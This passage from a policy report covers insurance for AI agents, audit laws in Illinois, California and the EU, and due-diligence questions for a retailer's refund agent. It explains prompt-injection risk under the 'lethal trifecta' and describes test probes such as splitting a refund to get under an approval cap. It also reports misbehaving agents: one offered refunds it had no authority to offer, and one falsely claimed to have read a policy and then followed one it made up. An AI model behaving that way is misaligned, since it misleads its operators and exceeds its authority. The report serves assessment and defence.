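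Testudo, another managing general agent, began selling insurance in January 2026 to medium and large companies that use generative AI. Its policy covers lawsuits filed during the policy period. Testudo also compiles data on American lawsuits over generative AI, which should give it a better loss history than most rivals have, at least for losses that end up in court. The policy might help the retailer if customers sued over leaked addresses, but not if the agent wrongly paid refunds, because those rarely lead to lawsuits.

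The closest match for the refund agent may be a policy that the cyber insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. It is meant to cover misdirected transactions and agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A retailer would want to know how Cowbell plans to determine, after a loss, what the agent was authorized to do. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policies covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it does not cover a retailer that rents an agent. An insurer can inspect a company's own model far more easily than a rented one that even the company cannot inspect.

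Leung and colleagues describe a nearly free way for an underwriter to check whether an AI agent can read private data, takes in content from strangers, and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It leaves an agent open to data theft by prompt injection, and filters that stop 95% of known attack patterns are not good enough, because an attacker can keep trying. The dependable defence is to remove one of the three abilities. The retailer's agent has all three, since it sees customer records, reads strangers' email and sends replies. Leung and colleagues found no public product that appears to price this combination directly, and they argue that insurers should make the check a condition of accepting a customer.

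### AIUC sets the test and sells the cover

AIUC has gone furthest in connecting insurance with assessment. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with more than 50 controls for problems such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter between annual audits. A certified vendor can then buy insurance with limits of up to $50 million.

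The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to complete the whole process. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), ElevenLabs' agents faced more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and "leading insurers" then offered a policy based on the results. The number of simulations indicates how much testing AIUC did, but a buyer would also want to know how many of the simulated attacks succeeded and whether the tests covered the tools that its own agent will use.

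That last question matters because the vendor has a lot of discretion. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The refund vendor could certify a version that only answers questions. The vendor also picks its auditor, and audit firms want repeat business.

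The more serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A strict test means fewer certificates and fewer policies to sell. Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuers paying for their own credit ratings, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

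AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This argument has some force, since an ordinary certifier keeps its fee when a certified product fails, whereas a company that pays the claims has reason to reject a bad agent. But how much AIUC would lose depends on who pays. Leung and colleagues list it with Armilla and Testudo among the managing general agents, which write policies on other insurers' behalf, and according to AIUC's announcement, "leading insurers" offer the cover. If so, those insurers pay most claims first. AIUC would lose commission, suffer a damaged reputation and find insurers reluctant to back it again, but all of this would happen after it received the certification fee. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that AIUC certifies but does not insure, or to harms that the policy excludes.

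The insurers behind AIUC have money at stake and don't sell certificates, so they are well placed to check its work. A buyer could ask whether the insurers have reviewed the tests themselves and what share of each claim AIUC bears. Without those answers, it seems about right to follow Zeltser's advice and treat the audit report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and to find out exactly which agent, tools and model versions it covered.

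### Models that underwriters may not examine

All of these checks require someone to be able to examine the AI system. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted partners because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, then asked how insurers could price risks from models that outsiders are not allowed to test. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, argued that insurers would charge more to cover the uncertainty instead of basing prices on actual risk, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

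If an underwriter knows only that the retailer's yearly chance of a $2 million loss is between 2% and 10%, the average yearly loss could be anywhere from $40,000 to $200,000. If a test showed that the chance was close to 4%, the underwriter could work from $80,000. Without a test, a cautious underwriter starts near $200,000, reduces the amount of cover, or declines. A careful retailer therefore pays too much or gets too little cover, much as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's market is offered too little because buyers can't verify its quality.

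Access alone would not be enough, because most published tests don't measure what underwriters need to know. A score on a programming exam, for example, doesn't show whether an agent will accept a forged receipt. Underwriters want to know how a model fails, how often, and whether it will fail at many customers at once, as Pocock told Reinsurance News. Standard benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, and they mostly measure performance under controlled conditions. By June 2026 top models were scoring around 95% or more on several of them, so the scores do little to distinguish one customer's risk from another's. Some models had also trained on the test questions. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists these problems among Gallagher Re's complaints, along with the practically infinite range of inputs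 that a deployed system can receive.

Gallagher Re's warning about restricted models applies more to some policies than to others. The refund agent runs on a model that anyone can buy access to, so an assessor can test it. The retailer's main risk from restricted models is that someone might use one to attack it. Cyber insurers, however, have to guess what attackers can do. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to data in Gallagher Re's report.

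Insurers can still learn about a restricted model from outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same hacking tasks. Underwriters could rely on assessors with close access, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, if those assessors are allowed to publish their findings and report them in a form relevant to losses. At present, assessors mostly study what a model could do if misused, which helps a cyber insurer more than an insurer pricing cover for an AI agent that handles refunds.

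### One fault, thousands of claims

The hardest problem for insurers is a single fault that affects many customers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss, but not a developer's mistake that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once.

The insurer with 1,000 retailers shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a fault in the shared model hits all the retailers at once, instead of a separate 5% risk for each. The average yearly cost is still $100 million (5% of $2 billion), but the insurer now pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $2 billion in the other, against premiums of $150 million a year. It would need an enormous reserve, which is expensive to hold, so it would have to raise the premium a lot or stop offering the cover.

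This example exaggerates, because customers set up their agents differently. One retailer might cap refunds at $50 and another might have an employee approve them, so a fault in the model may do neither much harm. But if the fault caused a loss at only 200 of the 1,000 customers, the insurer would owe $400 million. Insurers have reason to expect such losses, since a few developers supply the models behind a great many business tools. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper in which the broker warns that these failures could spread quickly across industries and countries, and that existing methods for modelling catastrophes handle them badly.

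Checking customers one by one does little to protect an insurer against a fault in a model that many of them share. An insurer could hold clean reports on 1,000 agents, but if the assessors ran similar tests, they could all have missed the same fault. A thorough test of the shared model would be more useful to the insurer than any single customer's report. So would asking applicants which model they rely on and what happens if it has to be switched off. The insurer could use the answers to limit how many of its customers depend on one developer.

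Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this build-up of losses across many customers, and they regard it as the only truly new insurance problem in AI. CSIS proposes that the US government cover the top layer of catastrophic AI losses, as it does for terrorism under a 2002 law. The government has a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents, but CSIS acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas AI models are used in millions of business processes and a single defect could cause losses in thousands of places. Someone who had been allowed to examine the model would have to certify that those losses had a common cause.

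## Where the law requires or rewards an outside audit

Where customers and insurers don't ask for an assessment, a government can require companies to undergo audits, license auditors, give audits weight in court, or employ its own testers. Lawmakers in Illinois, California and the European Union have tried all of these approaches, mostly with frontier developers in mind. None of the rules below requires the hypothetical retailer to commission a test of its refund agent.

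| Rule | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compels a yearly outside audit of the largest frontier developers | From January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Bars unregistered auditors from certain AI audits | From January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Lets expert auditors earn a state designation and makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit | Designation criteria due by May 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Commits signatories to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
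| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Lets the European Commission test models and fine their providers | Since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Requires an outside certifier for a minority of systems | From December 2027 |

### Illinois audits companies against their own promises

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. According to National Law Review, the law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that also take in more than $500 million a year, counting their affiliates. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet both conditions today, though cheaper computing may bring in others. Because the threshold measures computation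 and not what the model can do, a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation could escape the audit.

Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that sets out which levels of catastrophic risk the company watches for, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary.

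The company therefore writes most of the criteria for its own audit. Suppose one developer promises to test each major model for help with biological weapons and uses a weak test, while another promises a demanding test every month and skips two months. The first may pass its audit and the second may fail, although the second knows far more about its models. The law limits the problem by listing topics that a framework must cover, such as incident response and outside evaluation, but the list doesn't set a standard for any of them.

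The fines are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can enforce the law in civil court, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The auditor's access to records may matter more than the fine. From 2027 the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, and from 2028 the attorney general will be able to compare what a company tells the public with what its auditor found.

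National Law Review advises business customers to negotiate for audit summaries and prompt notice of incidents. The retailer could ask its vendor to pass on both from the model's developer. The summary would help the retailer judge whether the developer keeps its commitments on catastrophic risks, but it would not show how the refund agent handles a forged receipt.

A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Anthropic has backed the bill, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version. A few rules, such as New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, also apply to companies that only use AI, but the state laws on frontier models do not.

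### California regulates the auditors

Illinois requires audits, while California has so far focused on who may perform them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for outside audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither law requires anyone to undergo an audit.

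The first, AB 1405, makes it illegal from January 1, 2029 to offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. Registration itself proves little. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications it holds, the laws it audits against, and a description of its services and procedures. The duties that follow are stricter:

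- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at that company in the previous 12 months.
- Its report must describe the scope, the results, the limits of the audit and the repairs needed, and it must keep the report for at least ten years.

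The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules from the registry and refer it to the attorney general.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Under an earlier draft of SB 813, the auditor would instead have assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. A laboratory that spends a month attacking the refund agent is probably not conducting a covered audit, so it would not have to register, and its customer would not get the protections that come with registration.

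SB 813 adds a voluntary tier for auditors that want a stronger credential. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant has to disclose the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the agency has to consider its technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated organisation may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but those fees may not depend on the result. A company therefore can't pay extra for a clean report, though an auditor may still hope that one will win next year's contract.

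SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for verification organizations, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029 to open the registry. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued nine days after Newsom signed the laws, moved the criteria deadline up to May 1, 2027 and the registry deadline up to December 1, 2027. The Mondaq summary gives the correct registry deadline in one passage but May 1, 2027 in another, possibly because the order identifies the registry only by its section number in the Government Code. The order leaves the ban on unregistered audits at January 2029, so auditors will have 13 months to register if the agency meets its deadline.

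### From a shield in court to a piece of evidence

SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. Legislators replaced that text with a proposal on AI and changed the legal reward for an audit several times, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The first AI version of the bill would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, meaning that it could defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations were true. The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could have tried to disprove. Legislators then removed the presumption too. Under the law as passed, the fact that a company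 had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI.

A hypothetical example shows how much the reward shrank. A developer facing a $10 million claim with a 40% chance of losing would pay $4 million on average.

| Legal effect of the audit | Chance of losing | Average cost | Value of the audit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $4 million | $0 |
| Affirmative defence | 0% | $0 | $4 million |
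| Presumption of reasonable care | 15% | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Relevant but not conclusive | 35% | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |

A stronger reward would have created more of the demand for audits that the field badly lacks, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. When a certificate is worth $4 million in court, a developer can afford to look for the body most likely to grant one, and an injured person loses the case if that body makes a mistake. The final text's weaker reward reduces both the demand for audits and the danger of lenient certification.

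The remaining reward is uncertain. Mondaq's summary describes the clause as a possible protection for companies but describes its exact meaning as unclear. An audit could also hurt a defendant, because the report has to name the deficiencies the auditor found and the repairs it recommended, and a plaintiff injured by an unrepaired fault would want the jury to read it. In one respect the final clause is broader than the presumption was, because it applies to lawsuits over the "use" of an AI system as well as its development. The retailer could therefore point to an audit if a customer sued over a leaked address. But the audit would have to follow a standard the state has identified under the law, and the agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria.

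### What became of the November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked the agency to recommend by November 16, 2026 whether California should go further. The order listed four ideas: stationing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers file, requiring a "kill switch" that an outsider regularly checks, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report.

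The agency met the deadline, and the governor's office released the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, two days later. Its proposals would make the voluntary scheme compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main ones. The state would write baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and use. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Verifiers would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could challenge a shutdown order in court, but the order would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

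Two details bear on the independence of audits. One is a suggestion that state officials might assign assessors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The other is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund a public computing service. A surcharge does little harm if every developer must buy the same audit, but it would penalise a developer that buys more than the minimum.

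None of this is law. The recommendations need legislation, and bills left over from the previous session lapsed on November 30. The legislative expert Chris Micheli told CapRadio he thought a special session in December unlikely, because lawmakers meet for about two hours on December 7 to organise themselves and then break until January 4 (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who also takes office on January 4, has promised to put "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026).

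On December 1 Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing for them. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the voluntary scheme in SB 813, now proposes mandatory safety evaluations. Even with the order, developers will have no duty to admit a verifier until the Legislature passes a bill requiring it.

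### The EU relies on outsiders less than its reputation suggests

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses of AI. The provider of a general-purpose model that carries "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by testing it with simulated attacks. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. It does not require an outside evaluator.

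That commitment comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own testers, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while assessors are scarce, but a company could stretch it by setting its standards for evaluators too high. A public list of designated organisations, like the one California plans, would make it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator exists.

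Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest fine in Illinois. Unlike in a yearly audit, the company doesn't choose the examiner. But the Commission tests a model only when it decides to, so the process is more like an investigation than a routine check.

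Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI may assess their own systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that it complies. Biometric systems, such as those for remote facial recognition, are the main exception among the uses the Act lists. Their providers need an assessment by a notified body, a certifier approved by a national government, unless they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which often involves a notified body. The duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for products.

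A buyer therefore can't assume that anyone outside the vendor has examined a hiring tool just because it complies with the AI Act. The retailer's refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so its vendor wouldn't have to make the declaration at all.

### Washington tests models but requires no audit

No US federal law requires an outside audit of an AI model. The government tests models under arrangements with the companies, and outsiders can see little of those arrangements. In August, Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new federal process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, many of whose details are confidential. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division, but the White House recently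 asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they can come under political pressure, and a company in dispute with the administration might reasonably worry about who sees its results. Of two bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports under a uniform national standard, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

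### One standard or fifty

A developer that sells nationwide may soon have to meet several states' assessment rules at once. Illinois will require one audit a year. The Massachusetts bill would add three evaluations a year, and California's proposals would add continuous verification against the state's own standards. The software industry objects that such rules overlap but differ in detail, so a company pays several times for nearly the same assessment. The overlap also takes up examiners' time. Few people can examine a frontier model competently, and those who spend a month adapting one report for three states can't spend it looking for new faults.

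The industry would prefer a national standard. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wants the Congress that takes office in January to write one. At a hearing on AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would breed distrust, according to a summary on Citizen Portal. This argument has some force, since the registry requires little for entry and a customer could easily mistake a registration number for proof of competence.

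Supporters of state audit laws point to the lack of independent testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. There is no national audit requirement for a state law to duplicate, and voters seem to want one. In a survey this spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). States can also learn from each other. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according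 to *Trust but Verify* (2026) by Singer, Bateman and colleagues.

The objection is a strong argument against separate standards but a weak one against audits. Buyers also need common criteria, and Fathom found that these were lacking. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, so it has an interest in the remedy, but its complaint matches the industry's own. SB 813 partly addresses the problem by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements. The November proposal for state-written baseline standards could undo some of that, unless California adopts national and international standards for most of the content.

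A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would address both sides' concerns by combining compulsory audits with a single standard. Supporters risk getting a weak national standard that overrides stronger state ones. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who is campaigning for California's plan, thinks Congress is unlikely to do this soon and that a court challenge is the bigger threat.

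The largest developers have not opposed the states outright. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both of California's September laws, according to the Axios report. Those laws cost a developer money only if it chooses to buy an audit, so the bills expected in January will better show how much outside checking the companies will accept.

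## The diligence questions and the evidence that answers them

No law requires a test of the refund agent, so the retailer has to ask the vendor for evidence itself. Seven questions cover most of what it needs to know:

1. Which model, version, tools and data does the evidence cover?
2. What can the agent do without a human?
3. How does it fail, under attack and in ordinary use?
4. What happens to customers' data?
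5. Which incidents have occurred, and how did the vendor handle them?
6. Who can stop a release?
7. What changes after an update?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. A test result means little until the retailer knows which version the laboratory tested, and the retailer can't tell which attacks would be expensive until it knows what the agent may do on its own. If the vendor can't say which model the agent runs on, the retailer can stop there.

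The vendor can answer with four kinds of evidence. A policy document, which here includes a contract, sets out what should happen. A self-report, such as a completed questionnaire, is the vendor's own account of what does happen. A log is a record that software makes while the agent works. In an independent test, an outsider tries something and observes the result. The value of each kind depends on the question, and the ranking below is a judgement that another buyer might adjust.

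| Question | Best | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version, tools and data | Log | Independent test | Self-report | Policy document |
| Action without a human | Independent test | Log | Self-report | Policy document |
| Failures | Independent test | Log | Self-report | Policy document |
| Customers' data | Log | Independent test | Policy document | Self-report |
| Past incidents | Log | Self-report | Independent test | Policy document |
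| Power to stop a release | Log | Policy document | Independent test | Self-report |
| Updates | Independent test | Log | Policy document | Self-report |

Logs rank high throughout, but because the vendor keeps them, they deserve that ranking only if the retailer or an assessor picks the sample. Policy documents usually rank low because a company can write one in an afternoon. They rank higher where they give someone authority or where the retailer can enforce them in court.

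### Which system the evidence covers

A good answer includes the exact model version, the instructions the vendor has added, the tools the agent can use, the data it can reach, and a date.

The set-up around a model can change its test results substantially. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint experiment by the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes agreed on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and answering customers, and each built its own simulated workplace for them. Both tested the same three models ten times on every task. On the six tasks designed in Singapore, one model met every criterion for correct work and safe handling of data in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's set-up, but in only 21 of 60 in South Korea's. The vendor could therefore have an honest test report on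 the model its agent uses and still know little about the agent itself.

A configuration record exported from the live system is the best evidence of what is running today. A laboratory's report identifies only the version the laboratory received, and the vendor usually chooses that version, as it does under the AIUC-1 standard.

### What the agent can do alone

The vendor should list every action the agent can take, the limit on each, and what enforces the limit. A refund cap built into the payment system applies no matter what the agent does. An instruction telling the agent not to refund more than $200 is much weaker, because the model may misread it or a thief may get the model to ignore it. A vendor who says "there is a human in the loop" should also say which refunds that person sees and how often they refuse one.

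An assessor can test the limit by requesting a $250 refund and seeing whether it waits for approval, then requesting $600 as three $200 refunds. The approval log can show whether employees review the requests, which a short test can't. If an employee approved 400 refunds in a row, each within five seconds, they weren't reviewing them.

Limiting the payments an agent can make does not limit what it can promise. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that, in an earlier round of the same institutes' work, an agent meant to give delivery updates offered a customer cancellation and refund options it had no power to offer. The retailer could end up honouring such an offer, much as Air Canada lost money over a discount its chatbot had invented.

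### How it fails

An agent can do damage even when the customer is honest and no one is attacking it, though buyers tend to think of attacks. Baek and colleagues studied only this kind of failure, and one of their tasks closely resembles the retailer's. A customer asks for a refund, and the agent has to consult the company's policy, customer records, order history and billing data. A hidden risk flag on the customer's account changes the correct procedure. The agent has to verify the customer's identity and follow that procedure without revealing the flag, the details of the policy or the billing data.

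In South Korea's runs of this task and a similar one about a late delivery, two of the three models met 83% to 98% of the criteria for correct work, but only 0% to 20% of their runs met every criterion for safe handling of data. A buyer watching a demonstration would have seen a competent agent. The third model handled data safely across the six Singaporean tasks in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in South Korea, although it often made mistakes in the work itself. The retailer can't find out whether its vendor uses that model, because the institutes did not publish the models' names.

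An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent, since it cannot leak a customer record it never finds. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded safety checks that a run never reached, and reported how many they excluded. For one model on the South Korean tasks, this was 19% of the checks. The retailer should ask for this number along with any safety score, and for the number of verdicts a person reviewed. In the earlier round, another AI model graded the runs, and people who rechecked a tenth of them disagreed with 18% of its safety verdicts.

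Forged receipts and hidden instructions need separate tests. A list of the vendor's filters or a penetration test of its website does not show whether the agent can resist these attacks, because neither involves attacking the agent. Logs from other customers are useful for finding ordinary failures, because real shoppers do things that testers don't anticipate. However, the logs are poor evidence about attacks, because they don't include any that nobody has tried yet.

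### What happens to data and what has gone wrong

The retailer can follow one customer's email through the system to learn which records the agent opens, what goes to the model's developer, how long each company keeps the data, and whether anyone uses it for training. A general assurance of compliance with privacy law doesn't answer these questions. A log might show that the agent opened a customer's entire purchase history to process a $30 refund. Baek and colleagues count such unnecessary retrieval as a leakage risk in itself, because the agent may later repeat what it has read.

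An outside tester can check what the agent reveals to a stranger, preferably by testing it in every language the retailer's customers use. In one test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot, guardrails that worked in English could fail in Chinese, according to a case study from the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a nonprofit owned by a Singaporean government agency. Connecting the chatbot to company documents had improved its answers but also created more ways for it to leak information. Testing the agent can't show how long the model's developer keeps a copy of the data on its own servers. The retailer mostly has to rely on a contract for that, which at least gives it a claim if the contract is broken.

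A vendor that reports no incidents may have a safe agent, may count only lawsuits, or may not be looking for incidents. The retailer should ask what the vendor counts as an incident, then request the log of each one, including its cause, how long it took to notice, how it was repaired and which customers were told. The log has to record what the agent did with its tools, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In the institutes' earlier round, one agent failed to open the company's data-sharing policy, said it had read it, and followed one it had made up. An independent test can't reveal past incidents, but an assessor can recreate one to check that the repair works.

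### Who can stop it and what changes afterwards

The best evidence that a vendor can halt a release is the name of the person who can do it and a record of a time they did. A vendor that has released every version on schedule may never have needed a delay, or may have nobody able to impose one. A drill, such as asking the vendor on a Saturday night to switch off refunds, shows whether the vendor can switch them off, but not whether an executive would delay a launch.

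Outsiders struggle to answer this question even about the largest developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of nine AI developers, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. A vendor that builds on these models can't promise more restraint from the developer than the developer does. But it can delay its own adoption of a new model, and the retailer can insist on a switch that lets it turn off refunds without the vendor's help.

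The earlier answers may no longer hold once the vendor updates the agent. The retailer needs to know how much notice it will get, which changes trigger a new test, and whether it can stay on the old version in the meantime. It also needs to know what happens if the model becomes unavailable. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, and any vendor that had just moved to it would have needed a substitute at once. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, includes contingency plans for failures in other companies' AI systems, but such a plan is weak if nobody has tested the substitute with the refund tool.

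### Reading a certificate, a questionnaire and a scorecard

A vendor will often reply with a document it already has. The most impressive is probably a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The standard has 38 controls in nine areas, including impact assessments, data governance and relations with suppliers. According to RiskProfs, a risk management website, a company selects the controls that fit its risks, justifies leaving out the others, and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. The software company SureCloud says typical evidence includes model descriptions, records of where data came from, impact assessments and logs of human oversight.

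The retailer should therefore read the certificate in four steps:

- **The company.** The certificate may belong to a parent or a sister company of the vendor.
- **The activity.** Organisations that provide, develop or use AI can all obtain one, according to ISO/IEC (2025), in the rules for certifiers. A certificate might cover only the vendor's use of AI to screen job applicants.
- **The exclusions.** The retailer should ask for the Statement of Applicability. If the vendor has left out the control on communicating incidents, which ISMS.online lists as A.8.4, its reason had better be good.
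- **The current status.** The rules for certifiers provide for follow-up audits and recertification, and also for suspending a certificate or narrowing its scope. The retailer should confirm the present scope with the certifier and not rely on a PDF from last year.

The vendor may instead send the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance's older questionnaire for cloud services consists of yes/no questions. Yes/no answers can hide how often a vendor tests, since a vendor that tested for prompt injection once and one that tests every night can both truthfully answer yes.

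The Alliance also publishes vendors' results in a registry, and the level shows whether they were independently assessed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1 as a self-assessment without a third-party audit. A vendor can add a badge at that level through an automated check of its answers, but no outside auditor is involved. Level 2 requires an independent assessment.

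The Future of Life Institute's index grades model developers, so it doesn't cover the retailer's vendor, though it may cover the developer of the agent's underlying model. Seven experts reviewed public documents and company survey responses collected up to June 3, 2026, and graded each company on 37 indicators. Four of the nine companies did not return the survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. Only four of the indicators are safety benchmark scores. Most of the others concern what a company discloses, promises or has organised, including whistleblower protection and engagement with regulators. Each reviewer also decides how to weight the indicators, so the retailer can learn very little about refunds from a half-grade difference between two developers.

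| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version, tools and data | The activities within its scope | The AI service the vendor describes | Developers' flagship models |
| Action without a human | Procedures for responsible use | Controls the vendor reports | Nothing on a customer's agent |
| Failures | Procedures for operation and monitoring | Security controls the vendor reports | Benchmark scores and outside testing |
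| Customers' data | Data governance procedures | Privacy controls the vendor reports | The developer's record on user privacy |
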